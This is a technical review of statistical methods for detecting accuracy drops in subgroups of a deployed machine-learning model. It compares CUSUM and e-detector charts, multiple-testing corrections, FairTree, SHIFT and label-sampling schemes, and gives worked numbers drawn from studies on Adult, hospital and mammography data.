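| 100,000 | 0.13% | 0.26% | 0.85% |

The 1% support threshold in the DriftInspector experiments suits the CelebA windows if the target is a 30-point drop, but it is too low for Adult. Adult subgroups with support between 1% and 3% add computing time and tests, even though the monitor will miss most 30-point drops in them.

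Raising the support threshold also shortens the list of subgroups, which allows a slightly lower alarm threshold. With a tenth as many subgroups as on Adult, the Bonferroni limit for t falls from 5.15 to about 4.70, and detecting the same drop takes about 17% fewer records. Support itself has a much larger effect, since a subgroup with five times the support collects records five times as fast.

A hospital that receives 2,000 labelled records a month and wants an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point drop within three months needs 256 records from a subgroup. Its three-month window holds 6,000 records, so the support threshold should be about 4.3%. To monitor subgroups with 1% of its patients, the hospital would need a window of 25,600 records, and the alarm could come more than a year after the model began to fail.

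## What does it cost to keep checking many subgroups indefinitely?

Correcting for 192,099 subgroups limits the false alarms in a single comparison of two windows. A deployed monitor repeats the comparison after every batch, with another chance of a false alarm each time. DriftInspector's measured false alarm rate on unchanged Adult data was 1.6% per comparison. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 comparisons on separate records is about 80%. When windows share most of their batches, successive checks give similar results, so the chance rises more slowly, but it keeps rising for as long as the monitor runs.

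Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, simulated 100 parallel streams of measurements, with no change in any stream. They tested an older rule that applies Benjamini-Hochberg at the 5% level after each step, for 400 steps. At each of steps 100, 200 and 400, about 5% of the runs had a false report, as intended. But 91% of the runs had a false report at some step, and a user who waited for the first report would have received it.

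A hospital that plans 400 comparisons could correct for all of them in advance. For the Adult subgroups, this would raise the Bonferroni limit for t from 5.15 to about 6.2, and reaching the higher limit would take about 44% more records. But the hospital would have to fix the number of comparisons beforehand, and each comparison would still use only the records in its two windows.

### Evidence from every possible starting time

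Two older methods, CUSUM ("cumulative sum") and Shiryaev-Roberts, accumulate evidence from one record to the next. Suppose a model is normally right 90% of the time in a subgroup, and we want to detect a drop to 60%. A right answer has a probability of 0.6 after the drop and 0.9 before it, so it multiplies the evidence for a drop by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. A wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 0.4/0.1, or 4.

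Nobody knows when a drop will start, so both methods treat every record as a possible start and multiply the factors from that record onwards. CUSUM keeps the largest of these products, and Shiryaev-Roberts adds them all up. Neither has to store the products, because each new value follows from the previous one:

CUSUM: new value = max(old value, 1) × factor

Shiryaev-Roberts: new value = (old value + 1) × factor.

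Both start at zero. Here are their values over five records.

| Record | Answer | Factor | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | wrong | 4 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 3 | right | 2/3 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 4 | wrong | 4 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| 5 | wrong | 4 | 42.7 | 101.8 |

A long run of right answers can't hide a later drop, because CUSUM restarts from 1 whenever its value falls below 1, and Shiryaev-Roberts starts a new product with every record. Hospitals use CUSUM charts to monitor surgeons. The version in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* adds the logarithms of the same factors instead of multiplying the factors, and it runs a second chart to detect improvements.

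False alarms for such charts are usually measured by the average run length, the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed. If a chart raises an alarm when its value reaches b, its average run length is at least b records. Raising b adds little delay in detecting a real change. After a drop to 60%, the natural logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.6 × ln(2/3) + 0.4 × ln(4), or about 0.31, per record. The chart therefore takes about ln(10,000)/0.31 ≈ 30 records to reach a threshold of 10,000, and about 37 to reach 100,000.

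Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts in a simulation with an average run length of 1,000. CUSUM had the shorter delay in the worst case, when the change came at the first observation. Shiryaev-Roberts was faster when the change came later, which is more likely for a deployed model that has worked well for some time.

A chart designed for a drop to 60% accumulates evidence on average only if accuracy falls below about 77%, so it could miss a lasting drop to 80% for a very long time. To catch smaller drops too, a monitor can run charts for several sizes of drop and average their values, which preserves the guaranteed run length. With three charts, the one that fits the drop has to reach three times the threshold, which takes three or four more records.

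Updating one of these charts after a batch requires only the subgroup's counts of right and wrong answers, which DriftInspector's matrix products already supply. The monitor then stores one number per subgroup between batches. Continuous monitoring therefore adds very little computation, and its main drawback is a longer delay in detecting drift.

### The first report when nothing has changed

Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that a finite average run length conflicts with controlling the error rates used in multiple testing. A monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even if no stream ever changes, and every stream it flags then is a false discovery. For a user who stops at the first alarm, the worst-case false discovery rate and family-wise error rate are therefore both 100%. Increasing the average run length to 10,000 or a million steps delays the false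 alarm but doesn't change either rate.

A monitor can avoid this only if it has some chance of never raising an alarm on unchanged data. Halme and Koivunen describe methods of this kind whose thresholds rise over time, so a later change takes longer to detect.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise called error over patience. It is the error rate at the moment the user stops, divided by the expected monitoring time, in the worst case over all possible starting times of the changes and all stopping rules with a finite expected duration. If the error over patience is at most α, a user who monitors for an expected B steps has an error rate of at most α × B.

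For a false discovery rate of 5% over 400 steps, α has to be 0.05/400, or 0.000125. The user may stop at the first report, after several reports or when money runs out, as long as it is within those 400 steps. The same α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, or 8,000 steps. But it gives no useful limit on the false discovery rate if monitoring continues for 8,000 steps or more, because the limit is α times the number of steps, which is then at least 100%. The method limits how fast the risk of error accumulates, so users still have to decide how long the protection should last.

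### A lower threshold for each further report

Dandapanthula and Ramdas control this measure with e-detectors, which are running scores that start at zero and never go negative. As long as the stream hasn't changed, an e-detector's expected value when the user stops is no greater than the expected time elapsed, whatever the stopping rule. CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts are both e-detectors. In the example, the average factor at 90% accuracy is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, so the expected Shiryaev-Roberts value rises by exactly one per record.

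Their main rule, e-d-BH, applies a version of Benjamini-Hochberg to these scores. It sorts the K streams by score and finds the largest r for which the r-th highest score is at least

K / (α × r).

It then reports the top r streams. With 100 streams and α = 0.000125, the threshold is 800,000/r. If the three highest scores are 500,000, 420,000 and 250,000 and the rest are tiny, the rule reports two streams, because both are above 400,000, the threshold for two reports. Neither reaches 800,000, the threshold for a single report. The third score is just below the threshold for three, which is about 267,000.

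The proof bounds the share of reports that are false. If the rule reports r streams, each false report adds 1/r to that share. Every reported stream has a score of at least K/(α × r), so 1/r is at most α/K times its score. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the total score of the unchanged streams. There are at most K unchanged streams, and each has an expected score no greater than the expected monitoring time, so the false discovery rate is at most α times that expected time.

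Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared this rule with two others in simulations of 100 independent streams over 400 steps. One, e-d-Bonferroni, reports a stream only if its score reaches 800,000. The other uses a separate chart for each stream, with a threshold of 8,000, which adjusts for the length of monitoring but not for the number of streams. In some runs, 10 or 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101. The delay is the average number of steps until a rule reported 80% of the changed streams at the same time.

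| Rule | Unchanged runs with a false alarm | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Separate charts | 97.0% | 61 | 68 |

Correcting for 100 streams with e-d-BH lengthened the delay by 39% when ten streams changed and by 13% when 50 did. The added delay is smaller when more streams change because each additional stream reported lowers the threshold. However, the first report tends to be incomplete. When 50 streams changed, the first report came after about 29 steps and named only two of them on average.

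### The price of more streams

Dandapanthula and Ramdas also prove a bound on the delay. Suppose m of the K streams shift by μ standard deviations at the same time. The rule will report at least r of them, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, once the number of steps after the change reaches

(4/μ²) × ln(K/(α × r)) + (8/μ²) × ln(m/(δ × (m − r + 1))).

The first term comes from the threshold and the second from chance variation in the evidence. Only the first depends on the total number of streams. Here are the first term's values for a single changed stream, with μ = 0.5 and α = 0.000125.

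| Streams | Threshold for one report | First term, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800,000 | 217 |
| 192,099 | 1.54 billion | 338 |

If the number of streams, K, increases from 100 to the number of subgroups DriftInspector has on Adult, the threshold grows by a factor of 1,921. The first term of the bound rises by only 56%, because it grows with the logarithm of K. For an 80% chance of detection, the second term stays at about 52 steps, so the whole bound rises by 45%.

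Monitoring for longer is also cheap. With 192,099 streams, extending the protection from 400 steps to 4,000 raises the first term by about 11%.

The bound is conservative. It gives 245 steps for an even chance of reporting eight of the ten changed streams among 100, while the simulated average was 85 steps. It is therefore more useful for comparing numbers of streams than for predicting the delay.

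### What is different about subgroups

In these simulations, every stream has a new measurement at every step, but in deployment most incoming records don't belong to a given small subgroup. For the drop from 90% to 60%, the evidence grows by 0.31 per subgroup record, so reaching the single-report threshold takes about 44 subgroup records when monitoring 100 subgroups and 68 when monitoring 192,099. At 1% support, that takes about 4,400 or 6,800 incoming records. The guarantee still holds if a batch contains no members of a subgroup, because the monitor can use a factor of 1 for that batch.

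A fixed-window t-test with an unlimited reference needs about 67 subgroup records to detect the same drop, but its threshold of 5 doesn't account for repeated comparisons. The chart needs about the same number and accounts for repeated comparisons over 400 batches. However, the chart's figure assumes that the subgroup's normal accuracy is known and that the size of the drop was guessed correctly.

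One scheme that Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe strictly controls the false discovery rate, with no allowance for monitoring time, and gives less weight to later starting times. It would need about 87 subgroup records to detect a drop at batch 400. For a drop at batch 4,000, it would need about 102, compared with 75 for an error-over-patience rule set up to last that long. The stricter guarantee is slower, but it may be worth the wait where a false report would have serious consequences.

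Overlap between subgroups doesn't invalidate the e-d-BH guarantee, which doesn't require independent streams. But each score must remain valid for someone who sees all the streams. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give an example where this fails because one stream reveals the next value of another. Overlapping subgroups receive their shared records at the same time, so neither reveals the other's next value. The bias from labels that arrive at different speeds could still violate the condition.

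Overlap also affects what counts as a false report. If accuracy falls among young women in the private sector, it also falls slightly among all women and among all private-sector workers. A report naming either broader subgroup is correct by this definition, even though most of its members are unaffected. On the other hand, if a drift produces strong evidence in 1,000 of the 192,099 subgroups, the threshold falls so far that the first term of the bound is only about 5% higher than for one report among 100 streams.

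### Estimated past accuracy

Assuming that past accuracy is known causes more trouble. An accuracy of 90% estimated from 200 reference records has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the true accuracy has always been 88%, the average factor is 0.88 × 2/3 + 0.12 × 4, or about 1.067, instead of 1. Over 100 records, the expected value of the product grows more than 600-fold, although accuracy has not changed.

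Most charts for such a subgroup would still stay low, because the growth comes from rare runs of errors. But at the threshold for 192,099 subgroups, false alarms would be roughly 70 times as frequent. If every subgroup had 200 reference records, about one in six would have a true accuracy at least one standard error below its estimate, so a list of that length would contain tens of thousands of such subgroups.

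A monitor can allow for uncertainty in the baseline by assuming a lower past accuracy. Using 86% instead of 90%, about two standard errors lower, raises the number of records needed from 68 to 104. Allowing for error in all 192,099 estimates at once would take a margin of about five standard errors and more than triple the original 68 records. A longer reference window is better where the records exist. For subgroups near the support threshold, the uncertain baseline can delay detection more than the correction for the number of subgroups does.

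In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) found a related problem when they used CUSUM to monitor differences in error rates between patient groups in simulated clinical data on 16 diseases. False alarms and missed shifts depended far more on which random set of patients the simulation had drawn than on the disease, so an alarm threshold tuned on one set of unchanged data didn't work reliably on another. They call this simulation an initial probe, but it suggests that hospitals shouldn't copy each other's thresholds.

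Retraining the model also changes its normal accuracy. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) introduces a CUSUM method that recalculates its limits as it runs. The method controls the false-alarm rate even if developers keep updating the model.

### Raising an alarm without naming a subgroup

Detecting that something has changed takes less evidence than identifying which streams changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared methods for both tasks on 50 streams, with each method set to an average run length of about 1,000. When 25 streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, e-d-BH, which identifies the changed streams, made its first report after about 27 steps, while a method that sums the CUSUM scores of all streams raised an alarm after eight. With five changed streams, the delays were 44 and 37 steps, so the summing method's advantage was much smaller.

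The difference arises because a monitor can't tell that a particular subgroup has changed without enough evidence from that subgroup's own records. Adding up scores helps less when subgroups overlap, since the same wrong answer may count in thousands of them. A threshold calibrated on independent streams would then be misleading.

One version, which raises an alarm when the sum of all e-detector scores reaches K/α, remains valid when subgroups overlap. The alarm comes no later than the first e-d-BH report at the same α, because e-d-BH reports r subgroups only if each scores at least K/(α × r), and those scores already add up to at least K/α. A hospital could use the sum as an early warning and wait for e-d-BH to name the subgroups. There seems to be no published test of this combination on itemsets. Dolin and colleagues describe identifying the affected subgroups as an open problem for monitoring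 in digital health, since their own tests measure only average performance.

The guarantees also apply only to the current list of reported streams, and a subgroup may drop off that list as more records come in. They hold only if each stream changes at most once. Extending the theory to a permanent record of all reports, or to a subgroup that recovers and fails again, would require counting the errors from successive decisions.

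### Subgroup charts in medicine

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, designed charts to monitor a model that predicts hospital readmission. Clinicians who trust the model may arrange follow-up appointments for high-risk patients. If the appointments prevent readmissions, correct predictions will look wrong. The charts adjust for this by weighting patients according to their probability of receiving the treatment they got.

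One design runs a CUSUM chart for each subgroup on a list chosen in advance and tracks the highest value. It checks whether enough of the model's positive and negative predictions turn out right in every subgroup. It scales the charts so that their chance variation is about equal, which stops the noisiest subgroup from dominating the maximum.

Feng and colleagues name three drawbacks. The chart's sensitivity depends on how well the listed subgroups overlap with the patients who are affected. The hospital has to collect more data before monitoring starts, because each subgroup needs its own standard. The limits also have to allow for multiple tests across subgroups and over time.

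Simulations of 4,000 patients tested the design, with a 10% limit on the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. Performance fell after patient 500, either for everyone, for a known subgroup with 40% of the patients or for a different subgroup with 35%. The subgroup chart tracked all patients, the known subgroup and everyone outside it. Whether it detected the decline faster than a chart of average performance depended on how widespread the decline was and whether the decline stayed within the known subgroup.

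A third design, which checks whether the predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup, was consistently the most sensitive of those that corrected for treatment. Predicted risks carry more information than a count of right and wrong answers, but the result is harder to interpret. This design can also raise an alarm because the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

The simulation was a fairly easy test of the choice of subgroups. Under the definitions in the appendix, about 85% of the patients in the supposedly unknown subgroup also belonged to the known one. The correction for multiple tests was also small because the simulation tracked only three overlapping groups. The results show that a short list can work, but they provide little evidence about a list of thousands or a failure in 1% of the patients.

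Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used a CUSUM chart to monitor simulated sequences of 200 batches, each with 1,000 mammograms drawn from a real dataset. From batch 101, they increased the share of a subgroup for which the model missed more cases. For Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, the chart gave one false alarm and detected the change after one batch. For patients aged 80 or over, it gave four false alarms and detected the change after two batches.

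Kundu and colleagues tracked the model's sensitivity (the share of positive cases it finds) over the whole batch, so these short delays don't show how quickly a chart of one subgroup would detect a change. They also raised the subgroup's share by 30 percentage points. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients make up only 0.8% of the original dataset, so the simulation removed most of the dilution from other patients' results. It changed the mix of patients but not how the model treated each subgroup.

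A separate sensitivity chart for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients would have very little data. The dataset's 217,672 images include 67 positive mammograms from this subgroup, so with the usual mix, one would arrive about every three batches. Detecting a fall in the model's sensitivity for them from 90% to 60% would require 68 positive cases if the list of subgroups were as long as Adult's, and collecting that many would take about 220 batches.

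## What does a support threshold miss, and what are the alternatives?

Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients make up 0.8% of the mammography data that Kundu and colleagues used, so a monitor with a support threshold of 1% would never check the model's performance for them. A threshold can also exclude groups that were rare in the training data and grew later. Some failures don't match any itemset, however many people they affect.

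### Small groups inside larger ones

Drift in a group below the support threshold can still be detected through a larger subgroup that contains it. If a group with support s loses d points of accuracy, a monitored subgroup that contains it and has support S loses (s/S) × d points. With s = 0.8% and S = 1%, the larger subgroup's loss is 80% as large as the smaller group's.

A support threshold misses much more when two common attributes rarely occur together. Suppose 8% of a bank's customers are self-employed, 8% are over 70, and the two attributes are unrelated. Self-employed customers over 70 then make up 0.64% of the total. If the model's accuracy falls by 50 points for this group, it falls by only four points among all self-employed customers and among all customers over 70. Starting from an accuracy of 90%, a t-test with a threshold of 5 would need windows of about 41,000 records to detect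 the four-point drop. Testing the small group directly would need only about 5,200 records.

Opposite changes in different subgroups can cancel out and hide a failure completely. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly and independently by race and sex, and a model that accepts only Black men and white women. The model accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it looks fair on each attribute alone, even though it rejects every Black woman.

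*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) cites *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the company over a seniority system that disadvantaged Black women hired after 1970. The court did not let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, and the judge worried that protected groups would proliferate.

DriftInspector would check all four combinations of race and sex in the first example, since each has 25% of the records. But with seven evenly split two-valued attributes, each full combination has only 1/128 of the records (0.78%), which is below the support threshold. If the model got better in half of these combinations and worse in the other half, in a checkerboard pattern, accuracy could stay the same in every monitored subgroup. An exact balance is unlikely, but a partial one would still hide some of the loss.

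### Groups that grow after training

DriftInspector's fixed list omits a group that makes up 0.3% of the training data, even if the group grows to 6% of later records and the model performs badly on it. In the Enron test, the monitor could report emails containing "schedule" because that word was common enough in the training data. If the company's automated messages had contained a new product name instead, the monitor could not have reported emails containing that name.

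### Failures that no itemset describes

An itemset can't describe loans whose monthly payment is more than a third of the borrower's income, because that condition compares two attributes. Any itemset of payment and income ranges will include some loans outside this group or leave out some that belong to it. Developers could add the ratio of payment to income as a column, but they would have to think of it first.

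Ranges with badly placed edges cause a similar problem. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, trained a random forest on the Adult dataset and added a constant error to its predictions for everyone under 25. When he grouped ages into ten-year ranges, his auditing tool placed the boundary at 35 instead of 25, because one range included both affected and unaffected people.

Mixing also delays detection. If only a fraction f of the records in a range are affected, the measured loss is f × d, and detecting it takes about 1/f² times as many records as it would in a range containing only the affected records. The wider range receives records 1/f times as fast, so detection takes about 1/f times as long. For example, a fault that affects half of a ten-year age range takes about twice as long to find.

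### Changing the list or the windows

The simplest remedy is to add important groups by hand. Each one is an extra row in DriftInspector's subgroup matrix, and 50 more rows hardly change the correction for 192,099 tests. Developers can also reserve half of the permitted 5% false-alarm rate for these 50 groups. This lowers their Bonferroni limit for t from 5.15 to about 3.48, so detecting the same drift in them takes less than half as many records. The limit for all the other subgroups rises to about 5.28, so they need only 5% more records.

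A named group can still have too few records for reliable detection. In a window of 4,070 records, a group that makes up 0.8% of the population has about 33, which gives an even chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 40%.

Unlike a fixed percentage, a minimum count gives a lower support threshold as the window grows. A minimum of 50 records is a support of 1.2% in a window of 4,070 records and 0.05% in one of 100,000. With 14 attributes, up to 33 million subgroups could meet the lower threshold. The Bonferroni limit would then rise from 5.15 to about 6.0, and each subgroup would need roughly 38% more records. Computation would increase much more, since there could be 170 times as many subgroups to check.

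The monitor can also use longer windows for rare groups than for common ones, adding up batch totals until each subgroup has enough records for a usable test. This delays detection for rare groups. An 80% chance of detecting a 30-point drop requires 125 subgroup records per window. At 1,000 labelled records a day, a group with 5% of the records supplies them in two and a half days, one with 0.8% in 16 days and one with 0.1% in about four months.

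Mining again on recent data adds subgroups that have grown enough to meet the support threshold. This is quick for a dataset like Adult, where mining takes at most 20 seconds. The correction for multiple tests stays valid if the monitor still selects subgroups by support alone. The monitor must keep its old labelled records, because totals for other subgroups aren't enough to calculate a new subgroup's past accuracy.

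Even then, there may be too little past data. A group that made up 0.3% of a 4,070-record reference window has about 12 records there. With so few, no current window is long enough to show a drop in accuracy from 90% to 60%. The developers would have to use a longer reference window or compare the group's accuracy with a fixed minimum.

### Watching the patterns themselves

A monitor can also mine both windows for frequent itemsets, compare each itemset's support, and report those that have become much more or less common. For example, a group that grows from 12 to 244 of 4,070 records has changed by about 15 standard errors, so the monitor would report it.

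This comparison needs no labels, but like any input-based detector, it can miss harmful changes and flag harmless ones. It is more useful for deciding when to mine again and which records people should label first than for deciding whether the model has failed.

### Weighting a difference by group size

Kearns and colleagues use a measure of unfairness that includes group size, so they need no separate support threshold. They take the difference between a group's rate, such as its acceptance rate, and the rate for everyone. A model passes if, for every group in a chosen collection,

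group's share of the population × difference ≤ γ.

For false positive rates, the share counts only the group's negative cases. The left side is the same kind of product as in the dilution formula. With γ = 0.005, a group that makes up 10% of the population may differ by up to five points, and one that makes up 1% may differ by up to 50 points. A group smaller than 0.5% can never break the rule, so γ also sets a minimum group size.

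The rule penalizes small groups more than chance variation alone would justify. A five-point difference in a group with 10% of the population and a 50-point difference in a group with 1% give the same product of size and difference. But the t-statistic grows with the difference and with the square root of the group's size, so it would be about three times as high for the smaller group.

Kearns and colleagues also explain why an audit can't cover every conceivable group. Any imperfect model is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong, so the audit has to be limited to groups with a simple description. These include itemsets and groups defined by a weighted sum of attributes, such as loans with high payments relative to income.

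For such collections, computation is a bigger obstacle than the number of records. With d yes-or-no attributes, there can be 2^d groups, but the number of records needed to estimate all their rates to a given precision grows only in proportion to d.

Kearns and colleagues show that the search itself is hard by proving that finding an unfair group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that beats guessing even if no rule fits the data well. Suppose a model accepts 50% of all applicants but 90% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Guessing "accepted" for members of that group and "rejected" for everyone else will be right 58% of the time. An unfair group therefore gives a rule that predicts the model's decisions better than a coin toss, and any such rule can be used to find an unfair group.

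Under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time on every dataset, even when the groups are itemsets of yes-or-no attributes. This limit applies to Apriori too, because the maximum number of frequent itemsets, 2^u/s, doubles with every added attribute. Mining works on the Adult dataset because it has only 14 attributes.

Because of this equivalence, any learning algorithm that predicts the decisions well can be used to search for unfair groups. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. Hsu and colleagues point out that such shortcuts offer no guarantee, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model is fair.

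Hsu and colleagues looked for guarantees when attributes are normally distributed. They found an efficient method for groups on one side of a straight boundary through the center of the data. Every such group contains exactly half the population, so the method doesn't help with small minorities. For straight boundaries in general, they prove that even determining whether an unfair group exists is computationally hard, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

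### SHIFT: learn a subgroup, then test it

SHIFT, a method by Singh and colleagues, uses learned subgroups to detect changes in performance. The user first sets a minimum subgroup size and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup above that size has lost more accuracy than this limit. It tests separately for losses from changed inputs and losses from a changed relation between inputs and answers.

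To test for a changed relation, SHIFT splits the data in two. On the first part, it trains two models to predict the error rate from a person's attributes, one under the old conditions and one under the new. Everyone whose predicted error rate has risen by more than the accepted loss goes into a candidate subgroup. SHIFT then uses the second part to test whether the loss in this subgroup exceeds that limit.

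The subgroup can have any shape, and SHIFT needs no correction for thousands of tests because it tests only one candidate. A single one-sided test at 5% has a limit of 1.645 instead of 5.15, so it needs about a tenth as many records to detect the same drop. If half of the data is used to find the candidate, the total needed is about a fifth as many. This advantage depends on finding the right subgroup in that half.

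Singh and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten attributes and a minimum subgroup size of 5%. The affected people had either a very high or a very low value of one attribute, a group that no single range can describe. When the relation changed, the learned rule identified the affected subgroup with 73.7% accuracy. When the inputs changed instead, SHIFT detected a subgroup's loss of accuracy in 94% of the datasets, compared with 46% for the better of two existing tests. However, it identified the affected subgroup with only 41.9% accuracy.

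SHIFT's second stage looks for the attributes responsible by testing whether a change in one attribute, or a small set of them, is enough to explain the loss in every large subgroup. In one simulation, two attributes shifted, but the model didn't use one of them, and that attribute had no effect on the answers. Three existing tests flagged both attributes, while SHIFT flagged only the one that mattered.

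SHIFT keeps an explanation unless the data contradict it, so with few records it may keep many wrong ones. Singh and colleagues recommend that a person check the explanations it keeps.

They did this for the readmission model and found that the two hospitals had extracted the number of emergency visits differently. After they corrected the extraction, SHIFT no longer detected a significant subgroup loss from changed inputs.

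For the insurance model, SHIFT pointed to demographic attributes, and the researchers compared ways of repairing the model by the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The original model scored 69.2 in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the score to 73.0, and updating it only for the affected subgroup, with only the demographic attributes, raised it to 74.8. Retraining for everyone also harmed another subgroup, where the retrained model scored 41.8 and the targeted update scored 66.4. The confidence intervals for these two scores are wide and overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

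The 5% minimum in the simulations is five times the threshold that Giobergia and colleagues used. SHIFT compares two fixed datasets, so a hospital that ran it every month would again need to correct for repeated tests.

### FairTree: splits without fixed ranges

Debelak's FairTree doesn't require numeric attributes to be divided into ranges beforehand. It sorts the records by an attribute such as age and keeps a running sum of how far each error is above or below the average. If errors are unrelated to age, the sum stays fairly close to zero. If errors are larger for young people, the sum rises through the younger ages and then falls back.

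In a simplified example with eight people, a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, and the average is 0.5.

| Age | 19 | 22 | 24 | 31 | 38 | 45 | 52 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running sum | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sum peaks at age 24, so the best place to split is between 24 and 31. To test the split, FairTree divides the peak by the standard deviation of the errors times the square root of the number of records. The result, 1.5 / (0.5 × √8) or 1.06, is below the 5% test's limit of 1.358, so eight people are too few to justify the split. The limit already allows for every possible cutting point, and FairTree adds a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes. After a significant split, it repeats the procedure within each part.

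FairTree also runs the test on squared errors, after removing the average error. The first test finds groups whose predictions are systematically too high or too low, and the second finds groups whose predictions are less reliable.

Debelak simulated 500 records with a minority whose average error differed by half a standard deviation. He compared the running-sum test with a version of FairTree that reshuffles the records.

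| Minority's share | Minority records | Running-sum test finds it | Reshuffling test finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 31.5% | 19.2% |
| 20% | 100 | 90.8% | 28.2% |
| 30% | 150 | 99.1% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 250 | 99.9% | 34.2% |

The running-sum version accepts parts with as few as ten records, but the table suggests that a useful minimum is closer to 100 for a difference of this size. It raised a false alarm in about 3% of datasets of 500 records with no difference. SliceLine found nothing in these simulations with its default setting, but with a more sensitive one it reported a subgroup in 94.3% of datasets of 100 records that had no real difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SliceLine, which ranks subgroups by a score and doesn't test their significance.

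Because FairTree chooses one attribute at a time, it can miss the kind of failure that Kearns and colleagues describe. If errors don't differ by race alone or by sex alone, it finds no first split and stops. In another simulation, an essay grader penalized only boys who wrote about one of two topics. Boys as a whole then had different errors from girls, so FairTree could make a first split, and it found the affected combination in every run. It was less reliable with correlated attributes. When only the topic affected errors but boys and girls tended to choose different topics, it identified the right cause in 66% of runs.

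FairTree examines a model at one moment, so it would also report groups on which the model always performed worse. To avoid this, a drift monitor could use the reference data to estimate the expected error for each record, then subtract that from the observed error. There seems to be no published test of this approach.

### One detector for each cluster

Running one detector for each cluster of similar records takes far fewer tests than running one for each combination of items. With five clusters, the Bonferroni limit for t would be 2.58 instead of 5.15. Cabrera Martin and colleagues used the first batch to set the centers of five clusters, then assigned each later record to the nearest center. When ADWIN raised an alarm in any cluster, they updated the whole model with the current and previous batches.

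The cluster method had mixed results against a single detector for all records. Updating after every batch, without any detector, was more accurate than the cluster method for ten of the eleven model types. For a random forest, updating after every batch had an average accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 78.6% for the cluster method, but used about 12,500 records for updates instead of 3,900.

Cabrera Martin and colleagues also tested sets of detectors assigned to random selections or fixed blocks of attributes, to see whether any division of the data would work as well as clusters. But every detector received the errors from all records, so each was in effect a copy of the global detector. Their accuracy was identical to the global detector's for ten of the eleven model types. The experiment therefore can't show whether meaningful clusters are better than arbitrary ones.

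The number of clusters acts as a support threshold, because k clusters each hold 1/k of the records on average. Following groups with 1% of the population would take about 100 clusters. A small minority that differs from other people in only one attribute may also be scattered over many clusters. Because the centers stay fixed after the first batch, a new kind of record joins the nearest old cluster, so clustering still misses groups that grow later. An engineer also gets no simple description of a cluster, such as "women under 36 in the private sector".

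### Choosing which records to label

When each label costs money, measuring accuracy in every subgroup may be too expensive. Ha (2022), in *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems*, proposed an early way to save labels, based on Bayesian optimisation. The method measures accuracy in a few subgroups and fits a statistical model that predicts accuracy in the rest, assuming similar subgroups have similar accuracy. It then labels records from the subgroup that seems most likely to have lower accuracy than the worst one measured so far, updates the predictions and repeats.

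Ha defined subgroups of the Adult dataset by age, race, gender and relationship, and found the worst one after about 100 measurements. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, it took 50 to 70. The saving is useful but limited, since these attributes allow at most 360 subgroups on Adult and 160 on the rental data. Each measurement also requires a set of labelled records from that subgroup. Ha's definition of the worst subgroup includes no minimum size, so a subgroup with a single record could rank worst because of one mistake. The method also looks for the subgroup with the lowest accuracy, which may not be one that has changed.

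Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, choose individual points to label instead of subgroups. At each step, their method, PASS, labels some points near those where the model has made large errors and the rest in areas PASS hasn't checked recently. It then tracks either the largest errors or the spread of the errors, using a moving average that gives more weight to recent steps.

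Pyeon and colleagues tested PASS on four artificial functions with two to eight inputs, using 20 labels per step. They set the alarm to go off falsely once every 200 steps on average. The table gives the average number of steps PASS took to detect a sudden change in the two-input function when about 20% of the labels went to areas not checked recently. The size of the change is in standard deviations of the noise.

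| Size of the change | 1% of the input space affected | 2% affected | 3% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 94 | 76 |
| 2 | 41 | 26 | 19 |
| 3 | 18 | 10 | 7 |

The largest change affecting 1% of the space took 18 steps, or about 360 labels, to detect. Random sampling would put only three or four of 360 labels in the affected area. For changes affecting 1% of the space, PASS had delays about 39% shorter on average than random sampling when half of its labels went to unchecked areas. But the weakest change took 120 steps to detect, not far below the 200 steps between false alarms, so an engineer would have trouble telling a real alarm from a false one.

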